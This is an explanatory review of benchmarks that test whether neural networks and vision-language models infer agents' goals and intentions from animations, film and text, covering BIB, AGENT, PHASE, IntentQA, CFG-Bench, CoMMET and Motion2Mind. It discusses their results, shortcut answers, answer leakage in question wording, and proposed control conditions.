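*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several infant experiments into short animations, seen from above, of shapes moving around a grid with walls. Each episode has eight familiarisation films and a test film. In the preference task, a shape goes to the same one of two objects eight times. The objects then swap places, and the shape goes either to the same object (the expected ending) or to the other object, now in the familiar place (the unexpected ending). Other tasks test, for instance, whether a program ties a preference to one particular agent or understands that an agent fetches a key only to get past a barrier.

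The program predicts each next frame or move as the test film runs. Its surprise score is its largest prediction error at any step. It gets a pair of films right if this score is higher for the film with the unexpected ending, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on films drawn from 28,000 simpler episodes. All three scored above 99% on a task about taking an efficient route, but only 26.3%, 47.6% and 48.3% on the preference task. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whatever it had done before. The third had learned the preferred place instead of the preferred object, which explains its score of 26.3%. The networks also predicted that agents would head straight for the object, which was right in at least 98% of pairs when there was no barrier, but in only 47% to 63% when the agent sometimes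 needed the key.

Later work has tried other kinds of program on this benchmark, including transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others, instead offers a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer what each agent is like from its behaviour over several films.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compares the Bayesian and neural approaches directly. Its 8,400 animations show a ball, cone or cube moving through a three-dimensional scene with walls, ramps and gaps. Some tests are about preferences and efficient routes. In others, the agent detours behind a screen, which then falls to reveal whether an obstacle explains the detour. The rest show how much effort an agent will make to reach each of two objects, then let it choose between them.

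The Bayesian program BIPaCK simulates how an agent would move, given its preferences and the effort each movement takes, and compares the result with the film. The neural network ToMnet-G learns from examples to predict agents' paths. People rated how surprising each film was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | One person | BIPaCK | ToMnet-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every type of film | 91% | 96% | 90% |
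| One type left out, then tested | | 94% | 65% |
| One scenario left out, then tested | | 94% | 71% |

ToMnet-G had learned shortcuts, although the programs' scores in the first row are about equal. In two of the four types of preference film, the agent always avoided the object behind the harder obstacle. The network scored 100% on those types and 57% and 67% on the other two. Without training on films in which the unexpected path goes through a wall, it scored 5% on them, so it nearly always gave the impossible path a lower surprise rating than the possible one.

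For these results, the simulator gave both programs the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene, so errors in perceiving the film can't explain ToMnet-G's failure.

### Will the actor follow the object or repeat the path?

General-purpose models can take a test like Woodward's without special training. In *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, Treger and Ullman (2025) tested eight vision-language models, which take text with images or video, and added newer models in a later revision. In the animate films, an actor such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects. In the non-animate films, a pendulum knocks something like a ball towards one of them. The objects then swap places, and the viewer chooses between two pictures of what happens next. The correct picture shows the girl going to the same object in its new place,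 or the ball repeating its original path.

Two hundred people each watched one film, and the models answered all 200. The last column gives discrimination, calculated here as the share of animate films for which the viewer predicts that the actor will follow the object, minus the same share for non-animate films.

| | Animate (% correct) | Non-animate (% correct) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
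| People | 75 | 81 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 | 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 | −0.12 |

Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the actor would follow the object in 37% of the films with a girl and only 6% of those with a ball, so it evidently distinguished between the two. Its performance on the films with a girl looks worse than guessing because it strongly favoured predicting a repeated path. GPT-5.2 instead favoured predicting that the actor would follow the object. Four models, including GPT-4o, made almost no distinction between girls and balls, or predicted slightly more often that the ball would follow the object.

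The models classified the actors as animate or inanimate with 98% accuracy on average. Treger and Ullman conclude that many of them recognise an animate agent without inferring that it has a goal. This resembles the gap in SimpleToM between identifying what Mary is unaware of and predicting what she will do. But the actors were familiar icons, so a model could recognise a girl without using her movement. The models were also given at most ten stills from each film. They had to name an object from the film, but the study reports no check on whether they detected that the objects had swapped places.

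Treger and Ullman also trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the input labelled the actor as animate or non-animate. The label had much the same effect as an intent cue. Networks that received it reached perfect accuracy on a small set of examples, while accuracy without it levelled off at about 80%.

### Dots at the joints

A point-light display removes the icon as well, showing a person only as a few moving dots at the main joints, with no face, clothes or room. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, on 158 clips of one person and 70 of two people interacting. The models had to name the action and, separately, infer the intention, choosing from three options each time. The table shows scores averaged across the six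 models.

| | Naming the action | Inferring the intention |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 36.9% | 38.2% |
| Two people | 34.3% | 35.9% |

Guessing would give 33.3%, and some individual scores were below that. Two human viewers got about 93% of the single-person clips right.

The models did equally badly at naming actions and inferring intentions, so they probably didn't recognise the movement. If they had seen it clearly but failed to understand its purpose, they should have done better at naming actions. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because both questions seem to have used the same set of labels, and someone who recognises "sweep floor" as the action has little left to infer about the intention.

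The models also received only eight consecutive frames of each clip, at 128 by 128 pixels. That is about a quarter of a second if the clips ran at 30 frames a second. People given the same eight frames might do much worse than 93%.

### Inferring a goal by simulating it

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) created PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of Heider and Simmel. Two trapezoids of different sizes and strengths move around a walled space, where they can push or carry circles. Each trapezoid has one of 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the red corner, reaching the other agent, or keeping it away from a corner. The two may cooperate, compete for a circle, thwart each other or ignore each other. People correctly identified 78% of the goals. They also judged whether each relationship was friendly, neutral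 or adversarial, and were right 89% of the time.

The researchers' program, SIMPLE, works backwards from movement to goals in the following steps.

1. It takes the path of every agent and circle in the film.
2. It proposes 15 hypotheses. Each gives both agents a goal and a strength, and specifies whether either of them wants to help or hinder the other. A goal that an agent has been getting closer to is more likely to be proposed.
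3. It simulates each hypothesis. A planner chooses the agents' moves, given what each can see, and a physics engine works out the pushes and collisions.
4. It compares the simulated paths with the real ones. The closer they are, the more probable the hypothesis.
5. It picks a short stretch of film, usually one where a simulation went badly wrong, and proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch. It then keeps or rejects the new hypothesis according to how well it explains the whole film. It does this for six rounds.
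6. It adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that share a goal.

For step 4, let *d* be the total distance between simulated and real positions over the whole film. The probability of the film under a hypothesis is then proportional to

*e*^(−0.05 × *d*)

Suppose the hypothesis that the red agent wants the circle in the yellow corner gives a *d* of 20, and the hypothesis that it only wants to block the green agent gives 60. The formula gives 0.37 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If the two were equally likely beforehand and were the only candidates, the first would now have a probability of about 88%.

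SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations for the other systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, were below 0.6. SIMPLE did worst on films in which two agents wanted the same circle in different places, identifying 59% of the goals, while people identified 76%. SocialGNN, a neural network, got none of the relationships right in those films. It often mistook a tug-of-war for cooperation, presumably because both agents and the circle move together.

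Physics mattered even when the agents ignored each other. A version of the program that recorded only facts such as "touching" or "on a landmark" could tell that these agents were ignoring each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals. It couldn't take into account whether an agent was strong enough to move a particular circle.

These results show that movement alone is often enough to recover a goal. It is less clear why Gemini did badly, because SIMPLE received exact paths while Gemini had to watch a video. SIMPLE also appears to use the same kind of simulator that generated the films, so its assumptions about how agents plan would fit them unusually well. The films have no narrator, but Gemini's prompt called the trapezoids "creatures" and listed every possible goal.

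### When the model has to act

In Watch-And-Help, a 2021 benchmark by Xavier Puig and others, a program watches a simulated person do a household task, such as setting a table. Without being told the goal, it then has to help that person do the same task in a different home. It does well if they finish sooner than the person would have alone.

This is close to Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, but without the control. The person always has a task to finish, so a program that always offers help is never wrong. A matched control would pair the helper with someone who had already finished.

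A model that works out a goal or a belief may also fail to act suitably on it. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) put two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The first agent knows which box holds the reward and must either guide the second agent to it or mislead it, using movement, gaze, facial expression and, every third round, speech. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the second agent opens. The prompts describe the agents' roles, preferences and positions, and in half of the trials they also tell the first agent to consider the other's beliefs.

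That instruction produced no reliable change in the behaviour of the 11 vision-language models. Most did not consistently move and look towards one box. InternVL-14B usually did, but the second agent's final choice had almost no relation to InternVL-14B's signals. PCM-LLM, a hybrid system with a separate component for representing beliefs, did much better. When the agents were competing and the first agent did not consider the second's beliefs, the match between the first agent's signals and the second's choice was 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. The match fell to −0.44 when the first agent was supposed to deceive.

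Yan and colleagues interpret the negative figure as successful deception. But by their measure, the first agent's gaze still pointed mostly towards the reward, so the second agent may have lost because it distrusted honest signals.

The study tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game. It is therefore good evidence that small models can fail to act on beliefs and roles they are explicitly given, but weak evidence about the largest models or the game's difficulty.

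### Positions and action logs as text

A researcher can also give a language model the positions as text instead of a picture. These are invented records of two clothespin scenes, with horizontal position and height in centimetres.

| Time (s) | Scene A: hand | Scene A: pin | Scene B: hand | Scene B: pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0, 150 | 0, 150 | −30, 150 | −30, 150 |
| 0.1 | 0, 150 | 0, 145 | 0, 150 | 0, 150 |
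| 0.2 | 0, 150 | 0, 130 | 30, 150 | 30, 150 |
| 0.3 | 0, 140 | 0, 106 | 45, 150 | 60, 145 |

In scene A, the pin falls away from a still hand, which then starts to follow it down. In scene B, the hand and the pin travel together until the hand slows and the pin keeps going. The table doesn't contain "dropped", "threw" or any other verb. A person can open a still hand on purpose, so the hand's later movement is important evidence.

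An action log is shorter and easier to read, but it reintroduces verbs, which can reveal intent. Recording "release" in both scenes avoids the leak, but it also hides the difference between them unless the log includes speeds or positions. Labels can leak intent too, since a column headed "target" identifies the goal.

The main drawback of coordinates is that language models are trained on far more prose than tables of positions. The tables also get long: a 20-second film of four moving things, recorded 20 times a second in two dimensions, takes 3,200 numbers. Leaving out most of the rows shortens the table but may remove the fraction of a second in which the pin left the hand. People can't easily read such tables either, so human participants should answer after watching an animation drawn from the same numbers.

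A clear record of events can still help a great deal, as PDDL-Mind's record helped GPT-4o infer goals. A model that fails on the film but succeeds on the record probably had trouble following the events.

### Did the model miss the movement or misread it?

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used several controls to separate what models see from how they interpret it. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 20-second films of two triangles. In some films, one triangle coaxes, mocks or tricks the other. In others, one chases or follows the other, and in the rest both drift about. The models saw each film as a grid of 16 stills and described what happened, in response to a prompt that had no words for mental states. Three other language models rated how much intention each description attributed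 to the triangles, from 0 to 5.

The nine models averaged 2.31 for the films of coaxing and trickery. Adults in a 2002 study averaged 4.3, but they watched the films and human judges rated their descriptions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One control was to number the stills. Five of the nine models then attributed the most intention to the coaxing films, less to the chases and the least to the drifting. None had done so without the numbers, apparently because those five had trouble working out the order of the pictures. But the average score for the coaxing films rose only from 2.25 to 2.31, so confusion about the order explains little of the low score.

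Zhang and colleagues also reversed the order of the stills for four of the models, without telling them. The average score for the coaxing films was 2.56, compared with 2.65 in the correct order. When the same models saw only one still, the coaxing score fell to 1.96, while the score for the drifting triangles rose from 0.98 to 1.48. Much of the intention in the descriptions therefore came from how the scene looked, and little depended on the order of the movements. People should see the reversed films too, since some may look just as purposeful backwards.

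Zhang and colleagues also ran a control that removes the need to consider another person's mind and changes little else. In a simulated tabletop scene, a person on the far side asks for the largest block, but a screen hides the largest one from that person, so the right choice is the largest block that both the person and the model can see. Seven of the nine models never chose it in 12 scenes. When the researchers took the screen away, which made the largest block the right answer, all seven models they retested chose correctly every time, so those models could evidently see the blocks and follow the request. This test is about what another person can see, not what they intend, but the same kind of control would work for tests of intention.

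None of the benchmarks described here pairs an accident with a deliberate version of the same act. An animation of the clothespin scene could combine these controls. In one conversation, the model would get the film and a question about movement, such as where the man's arm went after the pin left his hand. In another, it would get the film and the question about his intention. In a third, it would get the question about intention with the behaviour-only text instead of the film. People would do the same three tasks, using the same stills as the model.

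| Movement, from the film | Intention, from the film | Intention, from the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The model didn't see the movement properly |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It saw the movement but misread its purpose |
| Right | Wrong | Right | It can read the purpose but doesn't do so from pictures |
| Wrong | Right | Either | It answered from something other than the movement |

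A model could produce a single answer by luck, so each pattern should hold over many scenes. A model whose answers match the last row may have learned only that people at washing lines rarely throw their pins away. If so, it should fail on the version where the man throws his away.

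## What do models infer from film of people acting?

Film shows the faces, hands and rooms that animations leave out, and it can capture real accidents instead of simulated ones. But a test based on film still needs a question, an answer key and often a list of options, so its wording can also reveal the intention.

### Clips of things going wrong

Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 short clips from YouTube compilations of "fail" videos. In one clip, someone trying to jump off a raft trips and falls into the sea. Paid online workers marked the moment when the action stopped going as intended in about 14,000 of the clips, with three workers per clip. Their marks typically differed by about half a second.

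The models had three tasks. They had to classify about a second of film as intentional, unintentional or the transition between the two, find the moment of failure in a clip, and predict a failure shortly before it began. On the classification task, where guessing gives 33.3%, the best network scored 64.0%. It had been trained to recognise actions on more than 600,000 labelled videos, and a network without that training scored 59.4%. A simple program that used only the amount of movement in the film scored 44.0%, so movement could account for about a third of the best network's advantage over guessing.

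Sudden movement is fair evidence of an accident. Epstein and colleagues point out that a person who sits down slowly seems to mean it, while one who drops suddenly into a seat does not. But some deliberate movements, such as throwing and jumping, are sudden too. The label "unintentional" also covers failures that aren't accidents, including bad plans and a game between two children that one was bound to lose, even though the loser may have meant every move.

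Fail videos also have a recognisable look, with amateur camerawork and a build-up to a mishap. That look would help a model tell fail videos from ordinary ones, but it is little help in the classification task, because the intentional and unintentional stretches come from the same clips. A stretch from after the failure may show somebody already on the ground, so a model can recognise the outcome without detecting the slip. The dataset has no matched controls, such as the same person falling off the same raft on purpose.

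### Answering without the film

Later tests ask questions about a film in words, and a model can sometimes answer them without watching the film. A language-only baseline, which is a partial-input baseline for video, measures how often this happens by giving the model the question and any answer options but no pictures.

IntentQA, a test from 2023, pairs each video with a question about somebody's intention and five possible answers. Several sample items show people pointing. In one, a man points at a screen to direct a child's attention, and in another, pointing expresses a wish to drink, so the gesture alone doesn't determine the answer. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) reproduce the original scores and add one for their own model.

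| | Has the film? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | No | 20.0 |
| Best of six older video systems | Yes | 51.3 |
| GPT | No | 51.6 |
| Best system of 2023 | Yes | 57.6 |
| People | Yes | 78.5 |
| IntentVLM | Yes | 85.2 |

GPT scored 31.6 points above chance without the film. The best system of 2023 scored 37.6 points above chance with the film, so the words alone could account for 84% of that margin.

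IntentVLM scored higher than people on IntentQA, but it may not be better at reading intentions. Rahimi and colleagues trained it on IntentQA's training questions, so it may also have learned how the test's writers phrase right and wrong answers. They don't report its score without the film, which would help show how much it relies on that phrasing.

Results without answer options give some reason to doubt IntentVLM's multiple-choice scores. The full version of IntentVLM uses one model to propose several intentions and a second to choose among them. Without options, it scored 19.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers, while an ordinary four-billion-parameter model without the special training scored 19.8. Word overlap is a crude measure, since a correct answer in different words scores badly. Even so, IntentVLM's large advantage on multiple-choice questions had disappeared.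 Rahimi and colleagues explain that options narrow the possible answers and let a model exploit "structural shortcuts".

They also assume that the people in the films are not deceiving anyone or pursuing goals they can't reach, so that behaviour reliably reveals the goal. That may be reasonable for a robot helping in a kitchen, but it would be a poor assumption for a test that includes accidents.

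### Rules against leaky questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Description*, tried to prevent such shortcuts in building CFG-Bench, a set of 19,562 questions about 1,368 videos, mostly of everyday tasks. They had GPT-4o draft the questions, with instructions to avoid any that a model could answer from the wording alone or from a single frame. For the questions about intentions, the researchers then removed the multiple-choice options, and annotators reworked the questions so that models had to answer in their own words. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

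They also checked whether this had worked. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 5.37 on questions about intentions with the whole video, 1.70 with one frame and 1.59 with only the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro's score likewise fell by about 70% without the full video. In this test, unlike in IntentQA, most of the models' scores depended on the video.

Liu and colleagues also gave Gemini-2.5-Pro the questions in both formats. Each multiple-choice question had five options.

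| What the question asks | Multiple choice (% correct) | Own words (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| How the person carried out the action | 58.8 | 5.4 |
| Why the person did it, or did it that way | 81.9 | 5.2 |
| What the whole sequence of actions was for | 89.3 | 6.2 |
| What would change if the goal were different | 96.1 | 5.3 |

Gemini was much better at choosing why somebody did something than at choosing how they did it. If it had inferred the purpose from the movements, we would expect it to do better on the questions about how. When it had to answer in its own words, it did about equally well on both. People answering in their own words scored between 8.8 and 9.5 on the three kinds of intention question.

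The multiple-choice comparison isn't quite fair, because Liu and colleagues applied a stricter filter to the questions about how people acted. They removed questions that a model could answer without the video or from a single frame. Together with other faulty questions, these made up about 35% of the first drafts. They describe no such filter for the multiple-choice versions of the intention questions, so part of the gap may come from easy questions left in that set.

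### Captions that already contain the purpose

Test writers often turn a film into a written caption before writing any questions. In CFG-Bench, GPT-4o drafted the captions, and annotators corrected them under instructions to describe the intention behind the actions. In one sample caption, somebody shakes a cup twice "to drain it completely". GPT-4o then wrote the questions from the captions, and the model that marked the answers also relied mainly on the captions.

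The models under test never see the captions, so the purpose clause doesn't leak directly. But the correct multiple-choice option restates the caption as closely as possible, and the answer key contains whatever purpose the annotator saw. If the person in the film shook the cup out of habit, a model that answered "out of habit" would probably lose marks.

Generated picture stories can leak the answer more directly. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a set of illustrated stories that psychologists use with children. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote new stories on the same pattern, and a related model drew the pictures. Some of the stories gave away information about the correct answer, and some pictures showed it outright. In one, a mother apologises for not buying the right toy while the child can plainly see it. The researchers corrected the stories by hand and had to revise about 567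 of the 844 pictures.

The finished benchmark has 591 stories, and a model gets credit for a story only if it answers every question about it correctly. In 399 of the stories, the text contains everything the reader needs. On the intention stories in this group, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 90.5% with the text alone and 95.2% with the pictures added. These percentages are consistent with a set of 21 stories, so the difference is probably one story. GPT-5.4 rose from 76.2% to 85.7% with the pictures, but some other models did worse with them.

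In the remaining 192 stories, the reader needs the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 got only 26.8% of these intention stories right, GPT-5.4 got 24.4% and people got 40.0%. These are different stories, and people found them harder too, so the fall may not be the effect of taking the intention out of the text. Many of these stories may depend on working out what somebody can see. Chen and colleagues describe a girl who asks her father for "the big cookie" when the biggest one is on a shelf where he can't see it. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the biggest one.

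### Scenes and objects that suggest a goal

*CoMMET*'s cookie problem resembles an earlier finding. In *Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave 37 models two sets of questions about pictures. The first set had 100 questions about what people were trying to do, mostly in ambiguous everyday scenes. The second used pictures of a doll facing a group of cans and asked how the cans looked from the doll's position. All the models beat chance on intentions, and GPT-4o did nearly as well as people, but no model beat chance on the doll's view.

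The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the models (0.03), so a model's score on one kind of question barely predicted its score on the other. Gao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer an intention from context by learning which settings go with which actions, without picturing the scene from someone else's position. But they acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, because everyday scenes are more common in training data than dolls facing cans.

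Their intention items were also single pictures, which can't show persistence, correction or any other cue that depends on movement. A model has to rely on posture, objects and setting. These are often enough, since a person holding a kettle over a cup is nearly always making a drink, but they would not distinguish a dropped clothespin from a thrown one.

In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded the movements of two actors as they mimed activities such as shooting a basketball or playing the violin, without the ball or the instrument. They transferred 86 of the recordings to an animated character, which let them change the background and keep the movement exactly the same. Viewers either chose the action from four options or named it in their own words. Gemini 1.5 Flash did best of the six models on the plain background.

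| | Plain background (%) | Matching background (%) | Misleading background (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, four options | 52.3 | 68.6 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, own words | 19.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 |
| People, four options | 99.6 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| People, own words | 89.5 | 89.2 | 93.4 |

Gemini was far more likely to recognise a basketball shot when there was a basketball court behind the character, while people hardly needed the court. Gemini also mistook climbing for conducting an orchestra when the background was a concert hall. The models recognised nearly all of the same activities in ordinary film, which showed the ball, the court and the sports clothes. Good scores on ordinary film can therefore depend heavily on the setting.

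These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. The task is also closer to recognising an action than to reading an intention. Strictly speaking, the actor intends to portray a basketball shot, not to score. But changing the background is a useful control for any test of intention, because it shows how much a model relies on the setting.

### Body language, with a script

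Dialogue is another source of words in television footage. In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, Motion2Mind, from four-second clips of sitcoms, films and reality shows. Each clip contains a gesture, expression or posture, which annotators interpreted using a published dictionary of body language. In one task, the model receives the clip and up to a minute of the script, then chooses what the movement reveals about the person's state of mind.

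Some of the movements have no psychological meaning, and the correct answer is to say so. Like the thrown marker in the helping experiment, these items help identify viewers who find meaning in everything.

| | Movements with a meaning (% correct) | Movements without one (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Other people | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 65.5 | 30.0 |
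| Qwen2.5, 3B | 57.3 | 0.0 |

The larger Qwen model and o1 interpreted meaningful movements about as well as people without training in psychology, but did worse than those people when a movement had no meaning. For example, o1 interpreted a person who was just sitting forward as wanting to show empathy. A test without meaningless movements would have missed most of the difference between these models and ordinary viewers.

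The answers also depend on the dictionary, whose interpretations may not hold in every culture, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The states of mind include emotions and attitudes as well as intentions, so the scores don't measure only the reading of intentions.

The script seems to matter a lot in another task, predicting the next line of dialogue. o1 was right 95.7% of the time and the psychologists 90.0%. But when Lee and colleagues asked whether a particular movement appeared in a clip, o1 was right only 45.0% of the time and the psychologists 89.0%. Since o1 often misses the movement, it probably predicts the next line mainly from the previous ones. It may also have seen some of the scripts in training, since the clips come from popular channels. Testing o1 on the script without the pictures would show how much the film adds.

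### Did the model see what happened?

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 models with 11 people on 8,000 questions about real-world videos. The questions cover how things move, change shape and disappear from view, as well as what people are trying to do. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, got 57.3% right overall, while the people averaged 90.6% and none scored below 84.8%.

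Intentions were among the easier topics for the models. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 69.5% on them and GPT-5 scored 64.7%. The human scores aren't broken down by topic, so the gap between people and models on intentions could be larger or smaller than the overall gap of 33 points. The choice of clips may also have raised the models' scores. The researchers selected 11,328 clips from nearly 3.8 million by searching and scoring their written descriptions, which favours events that are easy to describe.

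To check whether the models had picked up the relevant visual details, the researchers paired 200 of the questions with simpler ones about the same frames, such as whether an object was present or what event took place. Six of the seven models tested got between 70.5% and 86.0% of the simpler questions right, each scoring at least 32 percentage points higher than on the original questions. The smallest model scored about the same on both sets (40.5% and 38.0%). Poor visual perception could explain the smallest model's errors, but not most of the errors the other models made.

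Cho and colleagues found a different result with mime when they had Gemini 1.5 Flash describe each movement before naming the action. On the plain background, its description was partly wrong in 54% of cases and completely wrong in another 16%. It described the movement correctly but misinterpreted it in only 13% of cases, as when it described a baseball pitch well but called it bowling.

The two findings are compatible, because seeing that a ball is present is easier than following an arm's movement. When Gu, Gong and colleagues classified 300 errors, the largest group (about 29%) involved losing track of what happened where and when. About 7% involved failing to connect an action with its goal. That share may be higher for questions about intentions, because the 300 errors came from all the topics.

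Models may also miss a movement because the frames they receive don't show it. A clothespin dropped from 1.5 metres lands in about 0.55 seconds. If a model gets one frame per second, the whole fall will happen between two frames about 45% of the time. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Pro the same videos at different frame rates, and its score for explaining single actions rose from 4.47 at one frame per second to 6.24 at eight. Qwen3-VL-8B improved up to four frames per second and then levelled off. Anyone testing whether a model can tell a drop from a throw should check that the frames show the pin leaving the hand.

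### Film or careful text?

Found film is realistic, but researchers can't control what happens in it. The person on the raft really did trip, and nobody can go back and film the same person jumping in on purpose. A director can film an actor doing both, but then the accident is faked, as it was in the helping experiment, and viewers may notice. Motion capture is a compromise because it lets a researcher keep one movement and change everything around it.

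Film also takes more work to produce than text. Cho and colleagues needed a motion-capture stage and two actors for 86 recordings, and ten annotators spent a month on the captions for CFG-Bench. A writer can produce a matched pair of text scenarios in an afternoon and change one phrase without touching the rest. But a writer has to choose which details to mention, whereas a film shows the washing line, the towels and the sky along with the pin, so viewers have to work out for themselves what matters.

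Text and film fail in different ways, so the best test would use both for the same event. An actor could perform the clothespin scene twice, once dropping the pin and once throwing it. People who don't know the actor's instructions would then write down the movements they saw, without naming any purpose. The text version would then come from people who weren't told the intention, though an observer who guesses it may still hint at it.

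As with an animation, a model that does well with the text but badly with the film probably has trouble getting the behaviour from the pictures. As a further check, the tester can ask the model to describe the movements without mentioning intentions, then give the description to people who haven't seen the film. If they can tell from it that the man threw the pin, but the model answers that he dropped it, the model saw enough and drew the wrong conclusion. If they can't tell either, the description leaves out the evidence, but the model may still have registered something it didn't write down. A vague description is therefore weaker evidence of poor perception than a wrong one.
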